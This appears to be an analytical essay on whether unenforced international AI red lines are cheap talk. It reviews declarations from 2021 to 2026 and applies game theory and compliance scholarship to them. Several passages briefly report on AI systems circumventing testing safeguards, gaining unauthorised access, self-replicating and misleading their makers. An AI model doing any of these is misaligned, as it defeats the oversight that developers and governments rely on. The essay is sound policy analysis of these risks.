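# Whether unenforced international AI red lines are cheap talk

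## What has been declared, and what the declarations lack

International AI red lines are limits that artificial intelligence should never cross, whatever the benefit, such as bans on letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon or using AI for mass surveillance. Since 2021, UN bodies, heads of government and the companies that build the most capable models have issued a series of declarations that set such limits or promise to. Hardly any of them gives outsiders a way to check whether the signatories comply, and none of the main ones specifies any consequence for a breach. Sceptics call this cheap talk, an economics term for messages that are free to send, bind no one and can't be checked by the listener at the time. Defenders answer that people and states often keep unenforced rules because they know from the rules what to expect of one another, or because breaking them becomes shameful.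 Whether the declarations restrain anyone depends partly on their wording, which often commits signatories to less than the titles suggest.

### The terms

The definition accompanying the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) describes a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, run the campaign together. A red line on use restricts what people do with a system. For example, a city may own software that could score its citizens, but must not use it for that purpose. A red line on behaviour requires the system itself to be designed so that it does not, for example, copy itself to new machines, even when a user tells it to.

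Red lines on behaviour are much harder to write. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay published on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares two of them. Self-replication involves identifiable actions that a tester can look for, but "power-seeking" may not, since on some readings it includes gathering extra computing power to finish a harmless job. According to the essay, developers of today's language models also probably cannot prove that their systems will comply with even a well-defined red line. A company might therefore sign in good faith without knowing whether it complies.

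Verification means an agreed way for others to check whether a party is complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a standing body does this and has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a party for a breach, such as a fine or the loss of a market. A text with neither is unenforced, whatever its legal status. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is legally binding but has no inspectors. Most AI declarations are soft law, which means declarations, recommendations and pledges that state rules without legally binding anyone to them. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

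Much of the argument about red lines confuses a call for a red line with a declared red line or an enforced one. A call is a request, often from people with no power to grant it. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these. Nobody can break that statement, because no government or company committed to anything in it. A red line is declared when the parties whose conduct it covers say they accept it, and the charge of cheap talk is aimed at red lines of this kind. An enforced red line also has verification and sanctions. The European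 Union's AI Act comes closest, since it bans social scoring and some kinds of biometric identification outright and backs the bans with regulators and fines.

### The texts, from 2021 to November 2026

The oldest and most widely adopted declaration is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. It calls for a prohibition on AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct and treating them accordingly. These are red lines in the strict sense because they rule out particular uses. But a recommendation leaves each state to decide what to do about it, and the governments that adopted this one have very different ideas of what counts as surveillance.

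At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 technology organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by setting a very high one, and it remains free to move the threshold later. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework has one of the firmer thresholds. If a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattack, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* welcome these frameworks but say the definitions still need to be harmonised and strengthened across companies. Also at Seoul, according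 to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement committing themselves to identify thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest of the declared red lines. It concerns one decision, it admits no exceptions, and the two parties are the leading AI powers, which rarely endorse the same text on AI. It is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. The campaigners behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* list a ban on giving AI either launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions", and say that the US and China have already accepted this principle. But the presidents' agreement covers only the decision to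 use the weapons. An AI system that filters radar warnings for the officer who advises the president would not obviously cross their line, though it might cross the campaigners'.

The Call came out on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the chemical weapons inspectorate. None of the supporters is a state. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and the campaign deliberately endorses no particular line, leaving the list to scientists and diplomats. The Call, like the scientists' statement of 2024, is therefore a request, and it is not evidence that the world has red lines or that red lines do not work.

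The organisers of the Call had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Instead, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. It contained no concrete commitment to regulate, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, and critics found it too generic to protect anyone.

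A more pointed text followed in September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said that over the summer capable systems had been circumventing testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. On 21 September the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa among the countries represented. The United States, China, France and Britain were not represented at that date. The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release, but they address this request only to the companies, not to legislatures that could make testing mandatory. They ask governments to coordinate standards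 and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" a new international body that would write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so the proposed consequence of crossing a threshold is a meeting.

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron gathered around 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and both states and companies signed the resulting declaration. The number of signatories varies by date. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, as the first press reports did. The official list of 10 November, in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the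 Japanese company Sakana AI no longer appeared. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The text also differs slightly between copies. The Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the matters that need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian copy omits the word.

The Paris text shows how such documents get signatures by qualifying their commitments. Frontier developers plainly commit to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, but they commit to support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies have therefore promised little beyond continuing whatever access they already give evaluators. On incident reports,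 the parties recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are the standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise has no effect where an authority has set none.

A firmer clause commits developers to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", without the qualifier "where appropriate". It covers operations "within their control", which presumably excludes copies that other people run from downloaded weights. Still, an outsider could in principle ask a signatory to demonstrate the shutdown mechanism, and most sentences in the declaration don't seem to allow a similar test.

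Two weeks after Paris, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states there to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres himself came closest to a red line that day when he repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons and called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable".

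| Text | Who adopted or signed | What they prohibit or promise | Verification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 member states | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | No outside inspection | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 20 technology organisations | Each sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk | No common check | None |
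| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 300 individuals and 90 organisations | A request for an agreement by the end of 2026 | Requested | Requested |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | A request for testing, incident reports and human control | States to "explore" an institution | None |
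| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on 10 November | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Hosts: the UN and Barbados | Talks on a risk framework; investment in capacity | Oversight proposed for the future framework | None |

Sceptics fairly point to the empty column on the right. The two columns beside it show a less expected gap, which is that no text combines a specific prohibition with a way of checking compliance. UNESCO's members and the two presidents ruled out particular uses of AI but arranged no way of checking. The signatories of 2026 have begun to discuss evaluators, incident reports and a verifying institution, but neither the Call for Control nor the Paris declaration forbids any specific use or behaviour.

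### What the campaigners themselves want

After the Paris meeting, CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same article notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits to risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. CeSIA's criticism carries some weight because the group helps to run the largest campaign for red lines, so it can hardly be hostile to declaring them.

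The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* already asks for lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", and its organisers have sketched how these could work. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would write the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations severely. An impartial international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop auditing protocols and check that systems from any company or country stay within the lines.

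Under the sketch, each government penalises violators within its own jurisdiction. The organisers name no penalty for a government that ignores violations or crosses a line itself, though governments are the most likely offenders on nuclear command and mass surveillance. The international body could expose such a government, but the organisers don't specify what would follow.

Others have suggested loss of market access as a penalty that would reach across borders. The scientists of IDAIS proposed in 2024 that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations meet common standards, as judged by an international audit. Macron similarly argued in his message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they can sell. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to be able to cut off a model in an emergency,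 as "a condition of the sale". If governments adopted any of these measures, they would add a sanction to a soft-law text, but in the texts of 2026 the measures remain proposals.

The campaigners treat an unenforced line as a first step at most, and they published a timetable for the steps after it. States would endorse initial lines in Delhi in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would define clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations on them or a group of willing states would open talks on a treaty. The Delhi meeting produced no lines. The Geneva dialogue took place, and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. In late November he was still asking states to begin discussions, on a framework for managing risk rather than a list of prohibitions. His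 one-year target falls near the end of 2027, after he has left office.

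## The case that unenforced promises carry no weight

Sceptics argue that governments give up almost nothing by signing a declaration. A government that never meant to let software launch its missiles loses nothing by promising not to, and one that does mean to can make the same promise and enjoy whatever calm follows until somebody finds out. If both sign, nobody can tell them apart by their signatures, and since nobody will punish a breach, neither has gained a reason to behave differently. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. Their results support the sceptics in some situations and contradict them in others, depending mostly on how far the parties' interests conflict.

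### What a free message can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed speaker and a listener who acts on the speaker's report, where the two want somewhat different things. They found that the speaker can still convey some information when there is no penalty for lying, but can credibly report only a range that contains the truth.

Their standard example fits an AI developer talking to a regulator. Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey of later experiments, *Strategic Information Transmission*, calls it "uniform quadratic". Suppose the developer knows how safe its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants to grant latitude equal to safety, so a system at 0.6 should get 0.6. The developer always wants 0.1 more than that, and the regulator knows it. Each side's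 loss is the square of the distance between the latitude granted and the latitude it wanted.

The developer can't credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, a developer at 0.5 would report 0.6. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 from every report, the same developer would report 0.7, and it would offset any larger discount in the same way. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that a cruder message can be more credible because the speaker must choose between the truth and an exaggeration that may be too large to be tempting.

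If a developer reports "above 0.5" or "below 0.5", a regulator who believes the report grants the middle of that range, 0.75 or 0.25. A developer at 0.45 wants 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75, so it exaggerates and reports "above", as does every other developer down to 0.4. Once the regulator realises this, it lowers the grants to 0.7 and 0.2, and developers down to 0.35 then report "above". The cutoff keeps falling by smaller amounts until it settles at 0.3. The regulator then grants 0.15 for "below 0.3" and 0.65 for "above 0.3". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both grants. Any safer developer prefers to report "above" and any less safe one prefers "below", so both reports are honest. This is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

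With two ranges, the cut falls at ½ − 2*b*, where *b* is the gap between what the developer wants and what the regulator would grant. At a gap of 0.25 the cut reaches zero, so every developer would report "above" and the regulator would learn nothing. More generally, the developer can distinguish *N* ranges only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so three ranges need a gap below one twelfth. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial with code, computed how much the regulator gains from listening at various gaps.

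| Gap | Ranges the developer can report | Cut-offs | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.083 |

A regulator who hears nothing has an error of 0.083. At a gap of 0.1, a single crude sentence from the developer removes more than 60 per cent of that error, so a declaration can be cheap talk and still be informative. At a gap of 0.2, though, the developer can only distinguish the least safe tenth of systems from the rest. "We are above the line" is then true of nine systems in ten, so a regulator learns little from hearing it.

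The theory also permits a worse outcome, whatever the gap between the two sides' interests. If listeners ignore everything, speakers have no reason to choose their words with care, and if speakers babble, listeners are right to ignore them. Blume and colleagues note that in this example, before the speaker learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges, but the standard theory doesn't guarantee that they reach it. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely end up babbling when they have no reason to lie. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

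A declaration also has several audiences, which can make it more or less honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a speaker who would lie to each of two listeners in private tells the truth in public, because a lie that helps with one hurts with the other. For example, a developer may want investors to think its model is extraordinarily capable and regulators to think it is harmless, but a public statement reaches both. A second listener can also prevent honesty that would have been possible with only one.

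Conflicting interests of this kind may explain some of the vagueness in AI declarations. The Delhi statement, for instance, was a message any government could send. But diplomats also have other reasons to write vaguely, so nobody can infer from a vague text how large the disagreement behind it was.

### Promises about conduct

Red lines are mostly promises about what the speaker will do, which listeners have to judge differently from reports of fact. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has reason to keep it once others believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. If a friend tells you which restaurant she is going to because she hopes you will join her, her announcement passes both tests.

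The table applies two well-known games to two states, A and B, that can each keep or cross a red line. The numbers give each outcome's value to A, then to B. Farrell and Rabin use both sets of payoffs, but not to discuss AI.

| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the line | 7, 7 | 9, 9 |
| A keeps it, B crosses | 5, 8 | 0, 8 |
| A crosses, B keeps it | 8, 5 | 8, 0 |
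| Both cross | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by crossing the red line whether B crosses (6 rather than 5) or not (8 rather than 7). The same is true for B, so both cross and get 6, although both would have preferred the 7 they would get if neither crossed. A promise not to cross fails both tests here, because A wants B to believe it whether or not it is true, and A still gains by crossing if B believes it. B would also gain by crossing, even if B trusted A completely.

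People behave much as the theory predicts, at least when small sums of money are at stake. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment in which students in Barcelona played a prisoner's dilemma after one player sent the other a written statement of intent. Senders promised to cooperate in 79 per cent of rounds and kept about one promise in ten. Receivers hardly ever cooperated.

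The stag hunt seems more favourable to promises. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits separately, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each state now prefers to keep the line if the other does, because it gets 9 instead of 8. An agreement to keep the line therefore seems self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers to honour it as long as the others do. Many defenders of unenforced declarations have something like this in mind.

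Robert Aumann rejected that inference in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Suppose A distrusts B and has already decided to cross the red line. A will get 8 if B respects the line and 7 if B crosses it, so A will promise restraint to encourage B to respect it. A would make the same promise if it intended to keep it, so the promise gives B no reason to be more confident than before. Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness quotes, that their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

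B needs to be very confident that A will keep the line. If *p* is the probability that A keeps it, B can expect 9*p* from keeping it and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from crossing. Keeping it is better only if 9*p* is more than 7 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 7/8. A state that is 85 per cent sure its rival will keep the line expects 7.65 from restraint and 7.85 from crossing, so it crosses. Two states that both sincerely prefer mutual restraint can therefore promise it and then both break the promise. This makes Aumann's argument more awkward for defenders of red lines than the prisoner's dilemma, where they can blame the outcome on selfish aims.

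Automation in nuclear command might have this structure. Each of two rivals may prefer to keep slow human judgement in the loop if the other does too, but fear facing a faster opponent most of all. A rival that was secretly automating would still benefit if the other stayed slow, so it would have good reason to sign a joint statement supporting human control.

### When talk helps anyway

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still greatly help the hunters coordinate. Farrell had earlier suggested that the answer might depend on whether people speak before or after deciding. A hunter who has already chosen rabbits will say anything, but one who speaks before deciding may think that the promise has probably persuaded the other hunter, and that the stag is now the better choice.

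Charness tested this with several stag hunts, including one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In that version, both players cooperated in 77 of the 89 rounds in which the sender had promised to cooperate, but in only 17 per cent of rounds when nobody could send a message. When senders had to choose their own move before writing the message, behaviour was closer to what Aumann predicted.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) had earlier reported a less encouraging result from Manchester. Cooperating again made sense only for a player at least 7/8 confident that the other would cooperate. Even when both players had announced that they would cooperate, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative. In a nearly identical game, in which a player who meant to defect gained nothing from the other's choice, the figure was above 96 per cent. This strongly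 supports Aumann's explanation. In his kind of game, announcements did raise the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. But they also raised the share in which only one did, from 27 to 47 per cent, so many players who trusted a promise did worse as a result.

It isn't clear why the two experiments had such different results. One player spoke in Barcelona and both spoke in Manchester, but in an earlier coordination game that Charness reviews, announcements by both players worked better than announcements by one. The students in both cities knew one another's payoffs exactly, whereas governments have to guess, and a government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will disbelieve a promise it could have relied on.

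Cheap talk works best when a cheat gains nothing from other people's honesty. Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) give the example of a village where a hunt succeeds only if everyone joins in. Success is worth 1 to each hunter, and anyone who stays at home gets nothing. Each villager has a private cost of hunting, which may be slightly more than 1. If nobody can speak, nobody hunts. With two villagers and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1.1, each has at most a 91 per cent chance of finding the hunt worthwhile. The other will therefore hunt only at a cost below 0.91, which reduces the chance to 83 per cent, and the estimates keep falling until they reach zero. The villagers can solve this problem with one round of announcements about whether they are willing to hunt. Everyone whose cost is at most 1 says yes, and they all hunt if every answer is yes. A villager who said yes and stayed at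 home would gain nothing, so the answers are honest.

A treaty that takes effect only once every major power has joined uses part of this design, because no state has to restrain itself before the others have committed. But the temptation Aumann identified remains if a state can still profit by breaking the treaty while the rest obey. The sceptics' case depends more on how strong that temptation is among companies racing to build better models than on the wording of any declaration.

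### Whether states obey because a treaty asks little

Scholars of international law have argued over the same problem with treaties. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, recalls that research on compliance became marginal after the Second World War because realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, dominated the study of international relations. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner restated the sceptical view in economic terms in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). In their account, states pursue their interests, which may happen to coincide or may require coordination. In other cases a strong state coerces a weak one, or two states cooperate because each expects to deal with the other again. They argue that what lawyers call compliance is a by-product of these patterns and that the law itself has no independent effect on it.

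On this view, the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear launch decisions recorded what both governments already wanted, and it will last only as long as they want it. But almost any conduct can count as self-interested after the fact. If a state keeps a burdensome promise to protect its reputation, Goldsmith and Posner can call that self-interest too, but the state has that interest only because it made the promise.

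Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the American legal scholars most closely associated with the managerial school, began by observing that states mostly do what their treaties require. They argued that governments negotiate treaties to suit themselves, and that officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine because reconsidering every obligation each time it applied would take too much effort. When states fall short, the usual reasons are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change takes. Their remedies are clearer rules, technical help and discussion. Downs, a critic of the school, summarises its members in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant and that states rarely use sanctions of any sort.

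If the managerial school is right, the lack of sanctions in AI declarations is a small defect. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, showed how weak an inference from good compliance can be. They largely accept the compliance record that the managerial school describes. But they object that states choose which treaties to write and often write undemanding ones, so the policy lessons drawn from high compliance are "dangerously contaminated" by selection. If ten states ban something that nine of them never intended to do, at least nine will comply, but the ban can have changed the conduct of at most one. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They expect deeper agreements to need enforcement because such agreements create stronger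 temptations to cheat.

Companies could keep the Seoul commitments without changing their conduct, since each sets its own risk threshold. To judge whether such commitments work, one would have to know not just the number of signatories or reported breaches, but what the companies would have done without them.

Downs and colleagues undermine a common argument for unenforced agreements, but they don't show that such agreements never work. The link they draw between depth and enforcement fits the prisoner's dilemma, where a larger gain from cooperation usually comes with a larger gain from cheating. In a stag hunt, two states that would otherwise both have crossed the line can change their behaviour and raise their payoffs from 7 each to 9 each. Neither then needs the threat of a penalty to keep cooperating, but each needs enough confidence in the other, and a promise alone may not provide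 it.

### Making a promise expensive

The usual remedy for cheap talk is a costly signal, an act or statement whose consequences would deter someone who didn't mean it. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A government sinks costs when it spends something up front that it can't recover, as it partly does when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. For instance, a leader who makes a public commitment may face audience costs, the damage that voters or other governments inflict if the leader breaks it. This is one reason to take a public declaration more seriously than a private assurance.

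In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to an extreme case. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability to do so. An unconvinced rival might attack first out of fear. Patell and Guest consider private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk.

Sunk costs do little to signal restraint in a model where the United States may be either restrained or aggressive and its rival can't tell which. An aggressive United States gains more from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, because it hopes to dominate afterwards. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival can't infer restraint from the cost.

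Tying hands, or making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, can work, though mostly without revealing anything about intentions. Aggressive and non-aggressive governments both make the promise, and the aggressive one keeps it only if the penalty is at least as large as what it would gain from domination. A large enough penalty therefore restrains even a government that never meant its promise, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. For red lines in general, this suggests that sceptics ask for too much when they demand proof of sincerity, because a large enough penalty would be sufficient.

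Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs are large enough in their case. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments can normally retaliate in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might stop caring about those dealings. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, so their doubt is mainly about the size of those costs. Audience costs also depend on the audience noticing the breach. Even a rival that trusts the present government has to consider whether its successors will keep the promise, and whether the prospect of dominance will change the current leaders' intentions.

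Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures that could add up. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that define how its AI models should behave, give Congress a larger say before any first strike, and tighten oversight of secret weapons programmes. A more speculative proposal is for the country to put a large number of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host would be allowed to seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody knows how large this deposit would have to be, and that a state strong enough to break the promise might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

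The 2026 declarations impose hardly any costs that would deter insincere signatories. Developers who signed the Paris declaration will spend something on shutdown mechanisms, but a developer that intended to ignore the rest of the text could afford those too. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on accepting the Paris principles would penalize refusing them, but it would penalize breaking them only if governments also withdrew access after a breach.

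Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure whether the United States could dominate them or would want to. Reassurance then only has to keep a rival's fear below the point at which it would attack. Similarly, with Aumann's numbers, a state keeps to the line if it is more than 7/8 sure that its rival will too. Even a weak signal can therefore change the outcome if the state is already close to that threshold, for example by raising its confidence from 85 to 90 per cent.

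## The case that ignored lines do harm

Some critics think that unenforced red lines are worse than useless. When a developer or government crosses a declared line and nothing happens, they argue, onlookers learn that crossing is safe, and the next line restrains people less. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that declarations are cheap talk, because breaking a promise that nobody believed can't change anyone's expectations. A broken line can do harm only if some people relied on it, or if those who drew it could have spent the effort on something better. But even a small loss of trust can matter. In Aumann's stag hunt, a state that is barely confident enough in its rival to keep to the line will cross it if that confidence falls slightly.

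### Crossing lines without consequence

*Smokey, This is not 'Nam* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years, makes this case by listing lines that AI has supposedly crossed. People who talked about red lines assumed that a dangerous capability would appear, everyone would notice and something would change. According to the post, developers instead release the capability and people argue about definitions. For instance, when researchers reported that AI systems could copy themselves, the discussion on LessWrong turned to whether the result counted as self-replication, and hardly anyone asked what developers should do differently.

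The list is weaker than it looks because some of its lines were only ever proposals, such as keeping AI systems from acting independently online. Companies that crossed those lines broke no promise. The novelist Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post heads the list, replied that he hadn't been defining specific lines at the time and had only asked how people could decide when to stop. The post containing the list also treats self-replication as a line we are well past because Anthropic's newest model got top marks on the company's tests of autonomy. But that result shows only that the tests can no longer rule the danger out.

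David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, defended the argument in the comments. He favours red lines backed by enforcement, but thinks people should stop drawing lines without it, because each ignored line reinforces the impression that nobody can or will act. He compared the present practice to managers of a reservoir moving the "do not drink below this line" sign further down as the water falls. He worries that if an AI-enabled chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would see one more crossed line in a long series rather than an event far beyond any reasonable limit. He would rather governments acquired the means to monitor AI systems and shut them down.

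Von Wendt agreed that enforcement matters most, but disagreed that people should stop drawing lines in the meantime. He argued that giving up on lines would solve nothing, and that ignoring or redrawing a line is itself a signal. He also thought that failed lines were a reason to define better ones, and compared giving up on them to abolishing criminal law because someone had committed a murder. This comparison supports Manheim's argument more than von Wendt's. Laws against murder survive murders because the police usually look for the murderer, and Manheim's complaint is that nobody looks for whoever crosses an AI red line.

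Von Wendt and Manheim disagree partly about what a red line is for. Von Wendt wants rules for decisions that developers control, such as limits on computing power in training or required safety tests, whereas Manheim's example is a disaster that should trigger a response. Von Wendt's kind of rule is easier to apply because developers know beforehand what would break it, but he conceded that too many ignored rules would also make people numb.

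### Whether a line needs an obvious place

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in October 2025. He takes a red line to be a clearly identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed, and he found almost no such thresholds among the campaign's examples. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance. Models keep improving at self-replication tests, with no natural point to stop. The proposed ban on systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction had arguably been broken before the campaign published it.

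To show how little the format excluded, Habryka made up three red lines he considered terrible policy, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population. He couldn't see how they differed from the campaign's own. He expected trouble later, when signatories discovered they had endorsed very different things.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads CeSIA, replied that the vagueness was deliberate. He said that putting a specific line into the Call would probably have killed the project, and that his own team couldn't agree on wordings, some of which he thought would do more harm than good. He also denied that a line has to fall in an obvious place. In aviation and nuclear power, he argued, regulators pick a tolerable yearly chance of catastrophe, which he put at 1 in 10,000. The figure could have been ten times higher or lower, as long as a threshold existed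 and people acted on it. For AI, a technical body could turn the treaty's general language into measurable thresholds and update them as the science improves.

Segerie is right that an arbitrary threshold can work. A speed limit of 50 is just as enforceable even though 48 would have done as well. But his examples come from industries where a regulator holds the threshold in place and engineers can estimate the risk from long records of failures. An unenforced AI line has no such regulator, and if the line is arbitrary, a company that wants to move it can always claim that the new one is just as good. His technical body would solve this only if it were independent of the companies whose systems it judged.

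### How to loosen a line without repealing it

A party that finds a line inconvenient can usually get around it without renouncing it. In *Evading international law*, Búzás (2017) studied states that obey the letter of a treaty while intentionally defeating its purpose, a practice he calls evasion. In 2001 Britain wanted fewer asylum seekers from the Czech Republic, so it stationed immigration officers at Prague airport to turn likely applicants away before they boarded. The Refugee Convention defines refugees as people outside their own country, and British courts accepted that it didn't cover people who had never left.

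Búzás expects a party to evade a rule when the text covers less than the rule's purpose, the party has good enough lawyers to find the gap, and both obeying and openly violating the rule would be worse for it. Japan, for example, avoided the word "war" for its fighting in China in the 1930s. Stricter monitoring may do little against evasion, because an inspector would find that the state was following the rule as written. A court that interprets rules by their purpose can stop evasion, but no court interprets the AI declarations. Developers have even more freedom with their safety frameworks, since they can both interpret and rewrite them.

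Governments can weaken a red line by narrowing its definition. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests banning weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control". That could mean that a person must approve each target, or only that a commander chose the mission and can call it off. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described the weapons at issue as ones that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started. That definition would exclude a weapon with an off switch, even if the weapon chose its own targets.

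Companies can also shrink what a line covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's safety framework and said other policies would deal with it. OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. It acknowledges that the voluntary framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", so a system could cross one of the company's lines but not the other.

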